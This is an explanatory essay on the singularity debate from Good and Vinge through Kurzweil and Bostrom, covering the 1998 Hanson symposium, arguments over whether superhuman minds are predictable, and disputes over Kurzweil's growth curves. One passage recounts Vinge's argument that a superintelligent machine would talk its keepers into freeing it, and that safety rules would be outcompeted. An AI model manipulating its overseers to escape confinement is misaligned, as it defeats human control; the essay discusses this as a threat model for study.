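# Critiques of the Singularity Thesis and the Early Alternatives to a Single Superintelligence

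## What the singularity thesis says and who debated it

The singularity thesis is the prediction that accelerating technology, usually through machine intelligence, will bring a rapid break in human history. Its best-known version involves superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a mind would take over invention, and change would then come faster than people could follow. The debate ran mainly from 1993, when the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published the thesis's classic statement, to 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*. Futurists, economists, philosophers and the founders of AI safety took part, and they disagreed about nearly every step of the argument.

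### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, often because its value approaches infinity. The earliest known use of the word for technology is in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by his colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made in human life, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". He described the conversation in a single sentence that doesn't mention intelligent machines, and he didn't quote von Neumann directly, so the wording may be his own.

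The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the thesis with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good called the resulting escalation an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

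In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first published writing on the singularity. In an early passage that appears in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, he compares the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He also complained that an author now needed a nuclear war in between to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead.

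Vinge (1993) gave the full statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted that within thirty years humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. AI enthusiasts had already been promising such things for thirty years, so he committed himself to a range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might grow so intimate that their users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain itself. All but the biological route depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates largely on how steadily hardware had improved over the preceding decades.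 That is a weak basis for a date, and Vinge himself expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

He argues by analogy for a runaway growth in intelligence. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests variants in the world. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster than humans do would outpace them by a similar margin, and it would put some of its effort into making still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale.

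Vinge did not think anyone could stop the singularity, because advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that a country that forbids them only lets someone else get there first. He also doubted that a superintelligent machine could be confined. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, then over years of its own time it would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and that competition would favour unrestricted machines. He considered human extinction among the possible outcomes. He urged more work on intelligence amplification, meaning tools and networks that make humans and computers more capable together, because he thought it was an easier route than pure AI. He had hoped it would also be safer, but reported that he could not show this. He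 also described how the singularity might fail to happen. In that case, hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and no machine would ever wake up.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which set the date at 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that in his version, what grows is the rate of progress itself. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that technological progress follows an exponential trend, and he concluded from this that the singularity was inevitable and near. He argued that people fail to see it coming because they expect change to continue at the pace they have recently experienced.

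### The people and their meeting places

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers regretted that academics had mostly ignored Good's argument, leaving it to internet forums, popular books and independent workshops. On one such forum, the Extropians mailing list, people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology argued from the early 1990s about AI, nanotechnology and longer lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who posted there, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and finds that the hypothesis also plays a role in discussions of existential risk at Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley and the AI company Anthropic. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from its start in 2005 until it closed,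 according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. The economist Robin Hanson launched the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and Yudkowsky also wrote for it. In 2008 the two debated there at length whether one AI project could outpace the rest of the world.

Ten years earlier, Hanson had organised the first sustained criticism of Vinge. He thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. As Hanson (1998) records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to write comments. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and from September 6 to 20 anyone could join in on the Extropians list. Hanson had also invited Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Freeman Dyson, but none of them commented. Most of those who did were science-fiction writers or transhumanists, including Bostrom and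 Yudkowsky.

### One word for several claims

The symposium soon ran into the trouble that the participants did not mean the same thing by the word. In a comment that Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, Bostrom separated three ideas that Vinge had run together:

- Verticality: at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
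- Superintelligence: someone creates minds above the human level.
- Unpredictability: beyond some point people can foresee almost nothing.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition of the singularity. If the first two came true but the third, unpredictability, did not, it was unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other. He doubted that the third claim would come true even if the first two did.

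In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge reduced the claim to two points. He thought superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that its existence would lead to progress that people could understand less well than any in the past. He treated verticality as a likely side effect and denied that anything would become infinite. By "singularity" he meant what the word means in general relativity, a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one has to take over. He also remarked that discussions of his writing usually spread to quite different topics.

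His denial matters because critics sometimes dismiss the thesis by arguing that nothing physical reaches infinity. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute and another of the thirteen commentators, later counted nine meanings of the term in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). One was progress that becomes infinite within a finite time, and he found few people, if any, who thought it plausible. Another was the inflexion point at which growth begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of a runaway. Sandberg also pointed out that writers left open whether the break happens inside one small group or across the whole economy, and whether it happens on the time scale of computers, human lives or history.

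Yudkowsky sorted believers in the singularity into three schools in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), a post for the Singularity Institute's blog. He described a modest core claim and a strong one for each school.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
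| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Knowing what a smarter mind would do takes a mind at least as smart, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can apply their intelligence to becoming smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

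Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. On the strong event-horizon view, this is impossible because the forecaster would have to outguess a smarter-than-human mind. On the strong explosion view, the curve itself is wrong because human engineers set its pace, and machines that do their own engineering will not keep to it. Evidence for Kurzweil's curves is therefore not direct evidence for Yudkowsky's feedback loop, and refuting Vinge's horizon would not affect either of the other two claims.

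### The argument in five steps

Put together from its various advocates, the whole argument runs as follows.

1. Technology accelerates, and computing accelerates with it.
2. Machines reach the human level of general intelligence.
3. These machines improve themselves, and the process runs away to superintelligence.
4. One system gets far enough ahead to keep the gains.
5. The goals of that system settle the outcome for everyone.

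Hardly anyone relied equally on all five. Kurzweil relied mostly on acceleration, and Vinge derived his dates from it. The intelligence explosion that Good and Yudkowsky described requires only a machine good enough at designing machines, however slowly or unevenly people arrive at it. Bostrom set acceleration aside altogether. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, he wrote that the book was not about exponential growth or the "miscellaneous notions" that go under the name of the singularity.

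The advocates agreed with one another, and with several of their critics, on the second step. Hanson, for example, expected people to copy human brains into software, which is called emulation, and to run the copies faster than the originals. The opposition came from outside this group, mainly from the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, whose arguments against thinking machines Vinge acknowledged in 1993. In his 1998 reply, Vinge also described a more mundane way the step could fail. The best achievable software might improve only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so that a thousandfold gain in computing would bring only a small gain in what programs can do. He offered this as a scenario and did not claim it as a principle.

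The third step depends on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky all believed that the loop would run away. Chalmers distinguished this from a speed explosion, in which ever faster machines design faster processors, and noted that either could happen without the other. Hanson and the philosopher Max More, two of the symposium's commentators, doubted that the loop would run away, though both expected machines to match people eventually. Much of their disagreement with Vinge was about the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff, which Yudkowsky nicknamed "foom", lasts hours to months, too short a time for others to react. A gradual or soft takeoff lasts years or decades, and its effects are visible in the economy before it ends. Vinge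 expected a very fast takeoff but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be far safer.

The fourth step goes beyond the singularity thesis proper, and its main proponents were Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Bostrom called the result a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be an AI or a world government. The alternative is a multipolar scenario, in which several powerful AI systems or groups coexist and none dominates. A runaway does not by itself produce a singleton, since several projects might go through the loop at about the same pace. Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that the gains would spread through the economy. Vinge left the matter open. He worried about two states racing to build military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good, and each taking greater risks as the final hours approached.

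If one system does dominate, much depends on its goals. Bostrom made this point in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, a message to the Extropians list in late 1998. He wrote that the idea of a singleton implies nothing about its goals, and that one possible goal would be to let humans and their successors pursue their own ends without coercion. By Bostrom's account, Yudkowsky believed at the time that the world after the singularity could take care of itself. Bostrom replied that several futures might be possible, and that human choices made beforehand might decide among them. Yudkowsky later changed his mind and made it his life's work to develop what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are good for humanity and remain so as it improves itself.

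The fifth step is hard to reconcile with Vinge's claim that the singularity's aftermath is unknowable. Bostrom pointed out in his symposium comment that people who can foresee nothing about the world after the singularity have no reason to try to steer toward a good version of it, because they cannot tell how their actions would affect it.

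## Can minds above the human level be predicted at all?

Whether anyone can steer towards a good outcome depends on how much of Vinge's claim of unknowability survives criticism. The 1998 commentators attacked this claim more often than any other part of his thesis. Vinge remarked on the change, because most doubters he had talked to earlier had objected to the idea of a machine as intelligent as a person.

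### The case for an opaque wall

Vinge, himself a science fiction writer, wrote in his 1993 paper that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology may really do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond the wall. In an interview with the magazine Strange Horizons, he said that authors get around it by supposing that superhuman minds never arrive, or by forcibly keeping them offstage, so that the story can still have characters on a human scale. These writers' difficulties are weak evidence about the future itself, because a plot, unlike a forecast, needs characters whom readers can follow.

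Vinge's main argument is an analogy with animals. In *Singular Visionary*, he told the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly (1995) that the closest parallel to the end of the human era was the rise of humans within the animal kingdom, and that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Humans would be to later minds what goldfish are to humans. The unknowability claim is about strong superhumanity, a difference in the quality of thought that speed alone would not produce. Vinge called a human-like mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. On the Extropians list, he contrasted the arrival of strongly superhuman minds with earlier technical change, which the flexible human mind had been able to absorb.

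A popular restatement, Wait But Why's *Artificial Intelligence Revolution 2* (2015), replaces the goldfish with a chimpanzee. A chimp can become familiar with humans and skyscrapers, but it will never understand that humans built the skyscrapers, because in its world anything that huge is part of nature. It does not even wonder who built them, and humans in the same position would also not notice what they were missing.

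Vinge's other reason is that the new minds might not stay separate as human minds do. People's minds stay separate because they exchange thoughts through speech and writing, which carry little information per second. Machines could communicate much faster and vary the rate at will, so parts of a self could be copied and merged, and a mind could grow or shrink to fit the problem. In a 1996 sketch attached to his symposium reply, Vinge imagined billions of linked nodes, many of them superhuman, that join into very large minds for a hard problem and then break up into smaller ones. Much of what people know about one another depends on each person persisting and having their own interests. Vinge thought that even the usual notions of good and evil depend on minds being isolated and unchanging.

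Yudkowsky's own comment added another reason for caution, which was that people imagine the future by changing one thing about the present world. The norms they carry over come from evolution, everyday physics or bargaining among mortals, and he expected superintelligence to eliminate all of these. When asked what life after the singularity would be like, he answered "Mu", the Zen reply that rejects a question. But in *Singularity Analysis*, an essay on how an AI might improve itself, he denied advocating unknowability.

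### The objections of 1998

Hanson thought the goldfish analogy treated intelligence as a single ladder, on which no creature can understand anything much higher up. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between general systems and far more restricted ones. General systems can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Humans crossed that line when they acquired general language. Goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they cannot abstract at all, so their failure shows little about how well a human could understand something smarter. In Hanson's view, a mind can grasp the general nature of another if it can think abstractly and knows enough about minds. He allowed that the most competitive new minds might require concepts that nobody yet has, but saw little reason to think that no one could explain those concepts to people.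 One person does not have to understand everything, since groups already manage systems too complex for any single member.

This answers the goldfish comparison well and the chimpanzee comparison fairly well, because humans can at least ask what they might be missing. It does not prove that language was the last threshold of its kind. It also depends on having someone able and willing to explain, so it is little help to people who want to know what such minds will do before any exist.

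Damien Sullivan, another commentator, reached a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an abstract computer that can carry out any procedure any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Sullivan argued that many people, at least, seem able to act as universal machines. He thought a superhuman mind might find everything humanity has learned as obvious as counting, and explore further much faster, but a broad-minded person with enough time could still learn what it found. He compared this gap to the one between an old processor and a new one. A wristwatch and a computer differ in kind, and he had seen no sign of another such step above humans.

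This argument is weakest in its proviso about time and memory. Sullivan conceded that some ideas might have more parts than a human memory can hold, and that beings who think a thousand times faster might overwhelm everyone else. A person can also carry out a computation without understanding it, as a clerk with pencil and paper could follow every step of a program and have no idea what it was for. Universality removes one kind of absolute barrier, but it doesn't guarantee that a person could understand a superhuman plan within a lifetime, let alone before the plan takes effect.

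The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that few predictions are as close to certain as tomorrow's sunrise, and that calling an event predictable usually means only that some outcomes are more likely than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. The world after superintelligence would be wholly unpredictable only if there were no reason to think any future more likely than any other. Nielsen found that ridiculous, since people can already exclude some futures.

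The things Nielsen ruled out came from physics and computer science. Under special relativity, a faster-than-light signal could be used to send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no mind will ever send one. In 1982 two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and their proofs used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, also provides limits. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a compact description of it. Theorists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently in general. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, although the standard proof does not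 cover them. Only a proved limit is certain to apply to every mind, since humans may simply have failed to find a way around a conjectured one.

Nielsen admitted that such constraints are arguably not the interesting ones. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast in the present world.

Bostrom argued that some prediction is possible because humans will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so should be able to influence what those minds value. He expected the minds to then have the technology to make the world fit their values. One could therefore predict the long-run future by asking what the most influential people will value when the first superintelligence is built. Bostrom expected fairly few plausible answers. Each defines an attractor, the state of the world that contains as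 much as possible of whatever that answer favours. Under his track hypothesis, the future has several possible tracks, and once events have taken one, they continue towards its attractor as matter across the colonized part of space is gradually rearranged to fit.

The hypothesis needs three assumptions:

- The makers succeed in giving the system the values they intend.
- The system keeps those values.
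- It has enough power to impose them.

Bostrom defended the second by arguing that the idea of a clever being that revolts and finds a worthier goal comes, at most, from human psychology. The third depends on whether a superintelligence would dominate, which Nielsen doubted. The first is the weakest. Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, but he granted that a serious mistake could produce values that nobody chose. The list of possible tracks would then be long, and nobody could tell which one the world was on by surveying the makers' wishes. If several agents competed, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable.

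### How far Vinge retreated

Vinge conceded points to several critics. Hanson claimed that a creature with human cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, and Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He agreed with Nielsen that some clearly stated goals are unattainable even for superhumans, and told Sullivan that he didn't expect superhumans to discover first causes or compute effectively with infinite numbers. He also gave up a suggestion he had made to Kelly, that the singularity might explain why humans see no other civilizations, because advanced ones become too weird to interact with. Bostrom disagreed with that explanation, since he expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Vinge now thought that intelligent species destroying themselves would better explain the absence.

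Vinge still thought it very credible that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, which he called a mild form of his claim. He even described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well, one that would work somewhat as human minds already do. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person, but beneath it a vast number of unconscious processes would coordinate information and deliver extraordinarily good intuitions.

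On September 7, Hanson told the list he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge still liked the word for some reason. Hanson found the milder phrase hard to object to. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants a billion years from now might be very hard to envision. The radical part of Vinge's view was that the same change could take a few years, and Hanson wanted to hear the argument for that.

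Despite his retreat, Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong version in 1998, and he had not abandoned it ten years later. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a conversation from March 2008 in which Vinge placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, though he added that the point might become moot if humans grew smarter along the way. He recalled Moravec telling him in 1982 that he intended to "ride that curve", and that the transition would look smooth to anyone who took part. On this view, unknowability depends on the observer. A person whose mind keeps pace may understand each step, but that does not help someone who stays behind or lives before the transition.

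### Moves, outcomes and inner life

Much of the disagreement disappears once one distinguishes between predicting a superior mind's particular actions, predicting the outcome its goals will bring about, and knowing what its thinking is like from the inside.

In chess, the outcome can be easier to predict than the moves. A beginner facing a grandmaster cannot reliably predict the grandmaster's next move, because a beginner who could do so could play as well as the grandmaster. Yet the beginner can predict with great confidence who will win, knowing only that the grandmaster is trying to win and is good at it. Many final positions fit this prediction, and the beginner has lost in all of them. Against a more skilled opponent, the beginner would find the moves harder to predict but could be even more confident of losing.

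Vinge has good reason to think that people can't predict a stronger mind's individual moves, at least where its advantage matters. He may also be right that people can't know what such a mind experiences. Bostrom conceded that people might know that the future would contain the greatest possible amount of pleasure without having any idea what such pleasures would feel like. They might not even be able to compute what physical arrangement would produce the most pleasure. In that sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. But this would not stop people from usefully predicting much of what posthumans do.

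Even the animals in the analogy can predict smarter minds a little. Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and that some humans do try to catch butterflies. A butterfly's model of a human contains little more than a possible threat, but it is often right about that.

Any work on making a superintelligence safe depends on inferring outcomes from its goals. Designers need grounds for thinking that a system with one set of goals will leave the world better off than a system with another. Without such grounds, they would have no reason to prefer one design to another, and nobody could justify either a warning or a reassurance. Designers don't need to share the system's experience, and they cannot approve each of its moves in advance, since they want it to find moves that they would not. Vinge's own warning about confinement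 relies on the same inference. He used the machine's goal and speed to predict that it would escape, without knowing what it would tell its keepers.

Steering also takes less knowledge than forecasting. People choosing between two actions, A and B, have a reason to prefer A if P(good outcome | A) is greater than P(good outcome | B), even if both probabilities are low and the details of the future are obscure. Vinge partly accepted this in 1993, when he compared the singularity to an avalanche. He argued that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, so humans are free to set the initial conditions, although they may not know which nudge is right. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* uses a similar image from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, a rock balanced on a ridge between two valleys, and concludes that people must act before events pass beyond their influence. The image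 supports early action only if someone can tell which way a push will send the rock.

Strict unpredictability could be true even if, as Bostrom complains, it would leave no reason to steer the future. Bostrom himself grants in *The Future of Humanity* that needing a realistic picture of the future does not mean we can have one. Vinge's fluid minds also make it hard to predict behavior from goals. If selves constantly merge and divide, it may be unclear which of them has the goal or whether the goal outlasts the next merger. Bostrom's assurance that a superintelligence would keep its fundamental values applies much better to a single, stable agent than to a shifting population. Nielsen's limits would hold in either case, but they exclude too few possibilities to show whether such a world would be good.

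### A claim that ends inquiry

Sandberg objected more to the claim's effect on discussion than to the claim itself. He distinguished a prediction horizon, beyond which things get too strange to follow, from a "Transcension" in which people become something wholly different and unknowable. He thought the Transcension was the most dangerous version of the singularity. Discussions of it tended to end when someone said that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as believers end an argument by invoking the will of God. The idea also left people feeling helpless before something that seemed all-powerful and inevitable.

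In July 1998 one member of the list wrote that he did not see how anyone "who goes on two legs" could sensibly speculate about a superhuman mind. When Hanson offered a paper with mathematical predictions about behaviour after the singularity, Dan Clemmensen replied that it was well reasoned but began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about a superintelligence's structure and motives. Clemmensen's objection is better because he identified the premises that need evidence. Hanson reported that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for attempting this kind of analysis, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself, and that if the takeoff is soft, it is "a matter of life and death" that people do so.

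Others kept trying to predict what would happen once minds surpassed the human level. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, had already proposed a new kind of philosophy aimed at prediction. Decades later, Sandberg was still making the attempt, discussing energy supply, data centres and waste heat as physical bottlenecks in a world with superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025).

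Several commentators took the religious comparison further than Sandberg had. Max More found in the singularity "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and the novelist David Brin placed it in a long line of technical schemes for transcendence, alongside eugenics and the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Will technology help us transcend the human condition* notes that, oddly, people usually take the prediction that anything might happen as good news. Vinge suspected that he himself had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need, and he noticed how persuasive ideologies become when they present a desired outcome as inevitable. The resemblance is a good reason to check whether believers have accepted dates, inevitability or a happy ending on too little evidence. It has no bearing on whether engineers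 can build a machine that outthinks them, which depends on facts about machines and minds. Brin himself thought a singularity highly likely, partly because he found the alternative too awful to accept, and the comparison should make people distrust that kind of reasoning.

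## Technology curves and the dispute over extrapolating them

Ray Kurzweil was far more confident than Vinge that people could foresee the future, because he thought they could extrapolate past trends. His law of accelerating returns is the fullest defence of the first step in the singularity argument, that technology accelerates. He used it to predict when human-level AI and the singularity would arrive. Critics attacked nearly every chart he drew, and several who correctly faulted the charts were still wrong about AI.

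### The law and its dates

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution, in which he includes technology as well as biology, is a feedback loop that uses the best methods of one stage to create the next. For example, engineers design new computers on existing ones, so each generation helps speed up the next. As computers become more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving them, and the growth rate itself rises.

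Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 bought in constant dollars. The machines belong to five successive technologies, or "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off as it nears its limits. Engineers then move to another paradigm and growth resumes, so the successive S-curves together form one continuing exponential. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

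Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000. If C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y, the curve he fitted is:

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11

The exponent itself grows exponentially, which makes the growth doubly exponential. The formula gives these values:

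| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 1.2 |
| 1950 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.8 |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 |

The yearly growth factor keeps rising, but it is finite at every date. Kurzweil wrote that "the growth rates remain finite" and would only look infinite to people with unenhanced minds. He was therefore not predicting a finite-time singularity, in which the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, noting that doubly exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity at a definite date.

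Kurzweil also offered a small model to explain the curve. In it, V is computing power per dollar, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is the amount people spend on computing. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to N × V. If spending is constant, dW/dt = kW, and growth is exponential. If spending grows exponentially, growth is doubly exponential. The result depends on a given amount of computing adding the same amount of useful knowledge however much people already know. If new ideas get harder to find, growth is slower.

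To predict when AI would reach human level, Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. He accepted that hardware was not enough, and relied mostly on brain scanning for the software. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted a detailed understanding of every brain region within two decades. He expected computers to then pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by the end of the 2020s.

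The 2045 date comes from a second threshold. Kurzweil calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly his estimate for all human brains combined. A trillion dollars of spending in a year would then buy a billion times that estimate. Kurzweil chose this multiple as the threshold, and the curve does not change shape in 2045.

### S-curves and the missing knee

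Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, reviewed Kurzweil's book for the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. He argued that natural growth is never exponential for long. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he holds that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of a logistic curve, the standard S-curve. In logistic growth, the rate is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still remaining:

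X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) uses M = 100, a = 0.1 and t₀ = 50, and compares the curve with the exponential it resembles at the start.

| Time | S-curve | Exponential | Exponential is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5% |
| 30 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 14% |
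| 40 | 26.9 | 36.8 | 37% |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 100% |
| 60 | 73 | 272 | 272% |

At time 20 the two curves differ by 5 percent, which errors in historical data could easily hide. A forecaster who chose the exponential at that point would be wrong by a factor of two at time 50, and by far more after that.

Kurzweil agreed that every paradigm levels off and that physics limits how much computation matter and energy can support, but he replied that new paradigms keep replacing old ones and that computing would not approach the physical limit in this century. Modis answered that a chain of S-curves can form part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left to find.

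Modis is right that the curve must bend, but his example also shows that early data are a poor guide to where. With the same early growth, a ceiling of 100 gives a value of 4.74 at time 20, and a ceiling of 10,000 gives 4.98. Neither Kurzweil nor Modis can therefore tell from Kurzweil's charts whether a ceiling is nearby. An S-curve that levels off far above human ability would also be enough for Kurzweil's purposes.

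The two men also disagreed about the "knee of the curve", Kurzweil's term for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. He wrote in 2005 that technology was just reaching it. Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that an exponential has no knee. It multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, so it has the same shape everywhere, and any apparent bend comes from the scale of the graph. The curve of 2ⁿ seems to take off at about n = 6 on a graph that goes up to 1,000, and at about n = 16 on one that goes up to a million. The objection is correct, and a knee marks at most the time when people start to notice the trend.

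Modis then made a weaker argument of his own. He redefined the knee as the point when a growing process begins to affect society seriously, and placed it at 7 to 13 percent of the final ceiling for American oil production, transistor counts and world population. If computing had reached its knee, it could grow only by a further factor of 7 to 14. But he placed the knees by judgement, and for transistors he had assumed that growth would end by the late 2020s.

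### Milestones that crowd towards the present

Kurzweil claimed that progress as a whole accelerates, with the rate of paradigm shifts doubling every decade. He estimated that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of progress in the year 2000. He supported this with a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

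The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen the milestones to fit the trend line. The chart counts mammals, primates and humans as successive innovations, but a biologist could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows. Kurzweil had anticipated this kind of objection in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend.

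The fifteen lists show that Kurzweil did not invent the pattern alone, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Modis, who had collected them for his own research, reports that only twelve were independent. One came without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. The compilers may also share a bias towards recent events. An acquaintance told Modis that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and Modis wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. If people remember fewer events the further back they look, milestones will cluster near the present even if change is steady, and adding more lists by people of the same period does not correct for this.

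The chart also stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly went further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post on his site The Technium, arguing that anyone who drew such a chart in 1800, or at any other time, would have found the singularity happening just then.

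The arithmetic supports him. On such a line, the time from each milestone to the next is a fixed fraction of the time from that milestone to the present. If the fraction is one half, a milestone 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, with infinitely many before the present, or year zero. But year zero is a date chosen by whoever drew the chart. Moving it by 45 years makes no visible difference to a milestone a million years old, so only the last few points could help to date a singularity, and a bias towards recent events distorts those points most.

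Kelly's conclusion that the singularity is a mirage for anything that grows exponentially is too broad. His argument doesn't apply to the plot of 49 computers, because its horizontal axis shows calendar years. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* notes that the points on the milestone chart lie along a hyperbola, not an exponential curve. A hyperbola has a vertical asymptote of the kind that Kurzweil said he was not predicting.

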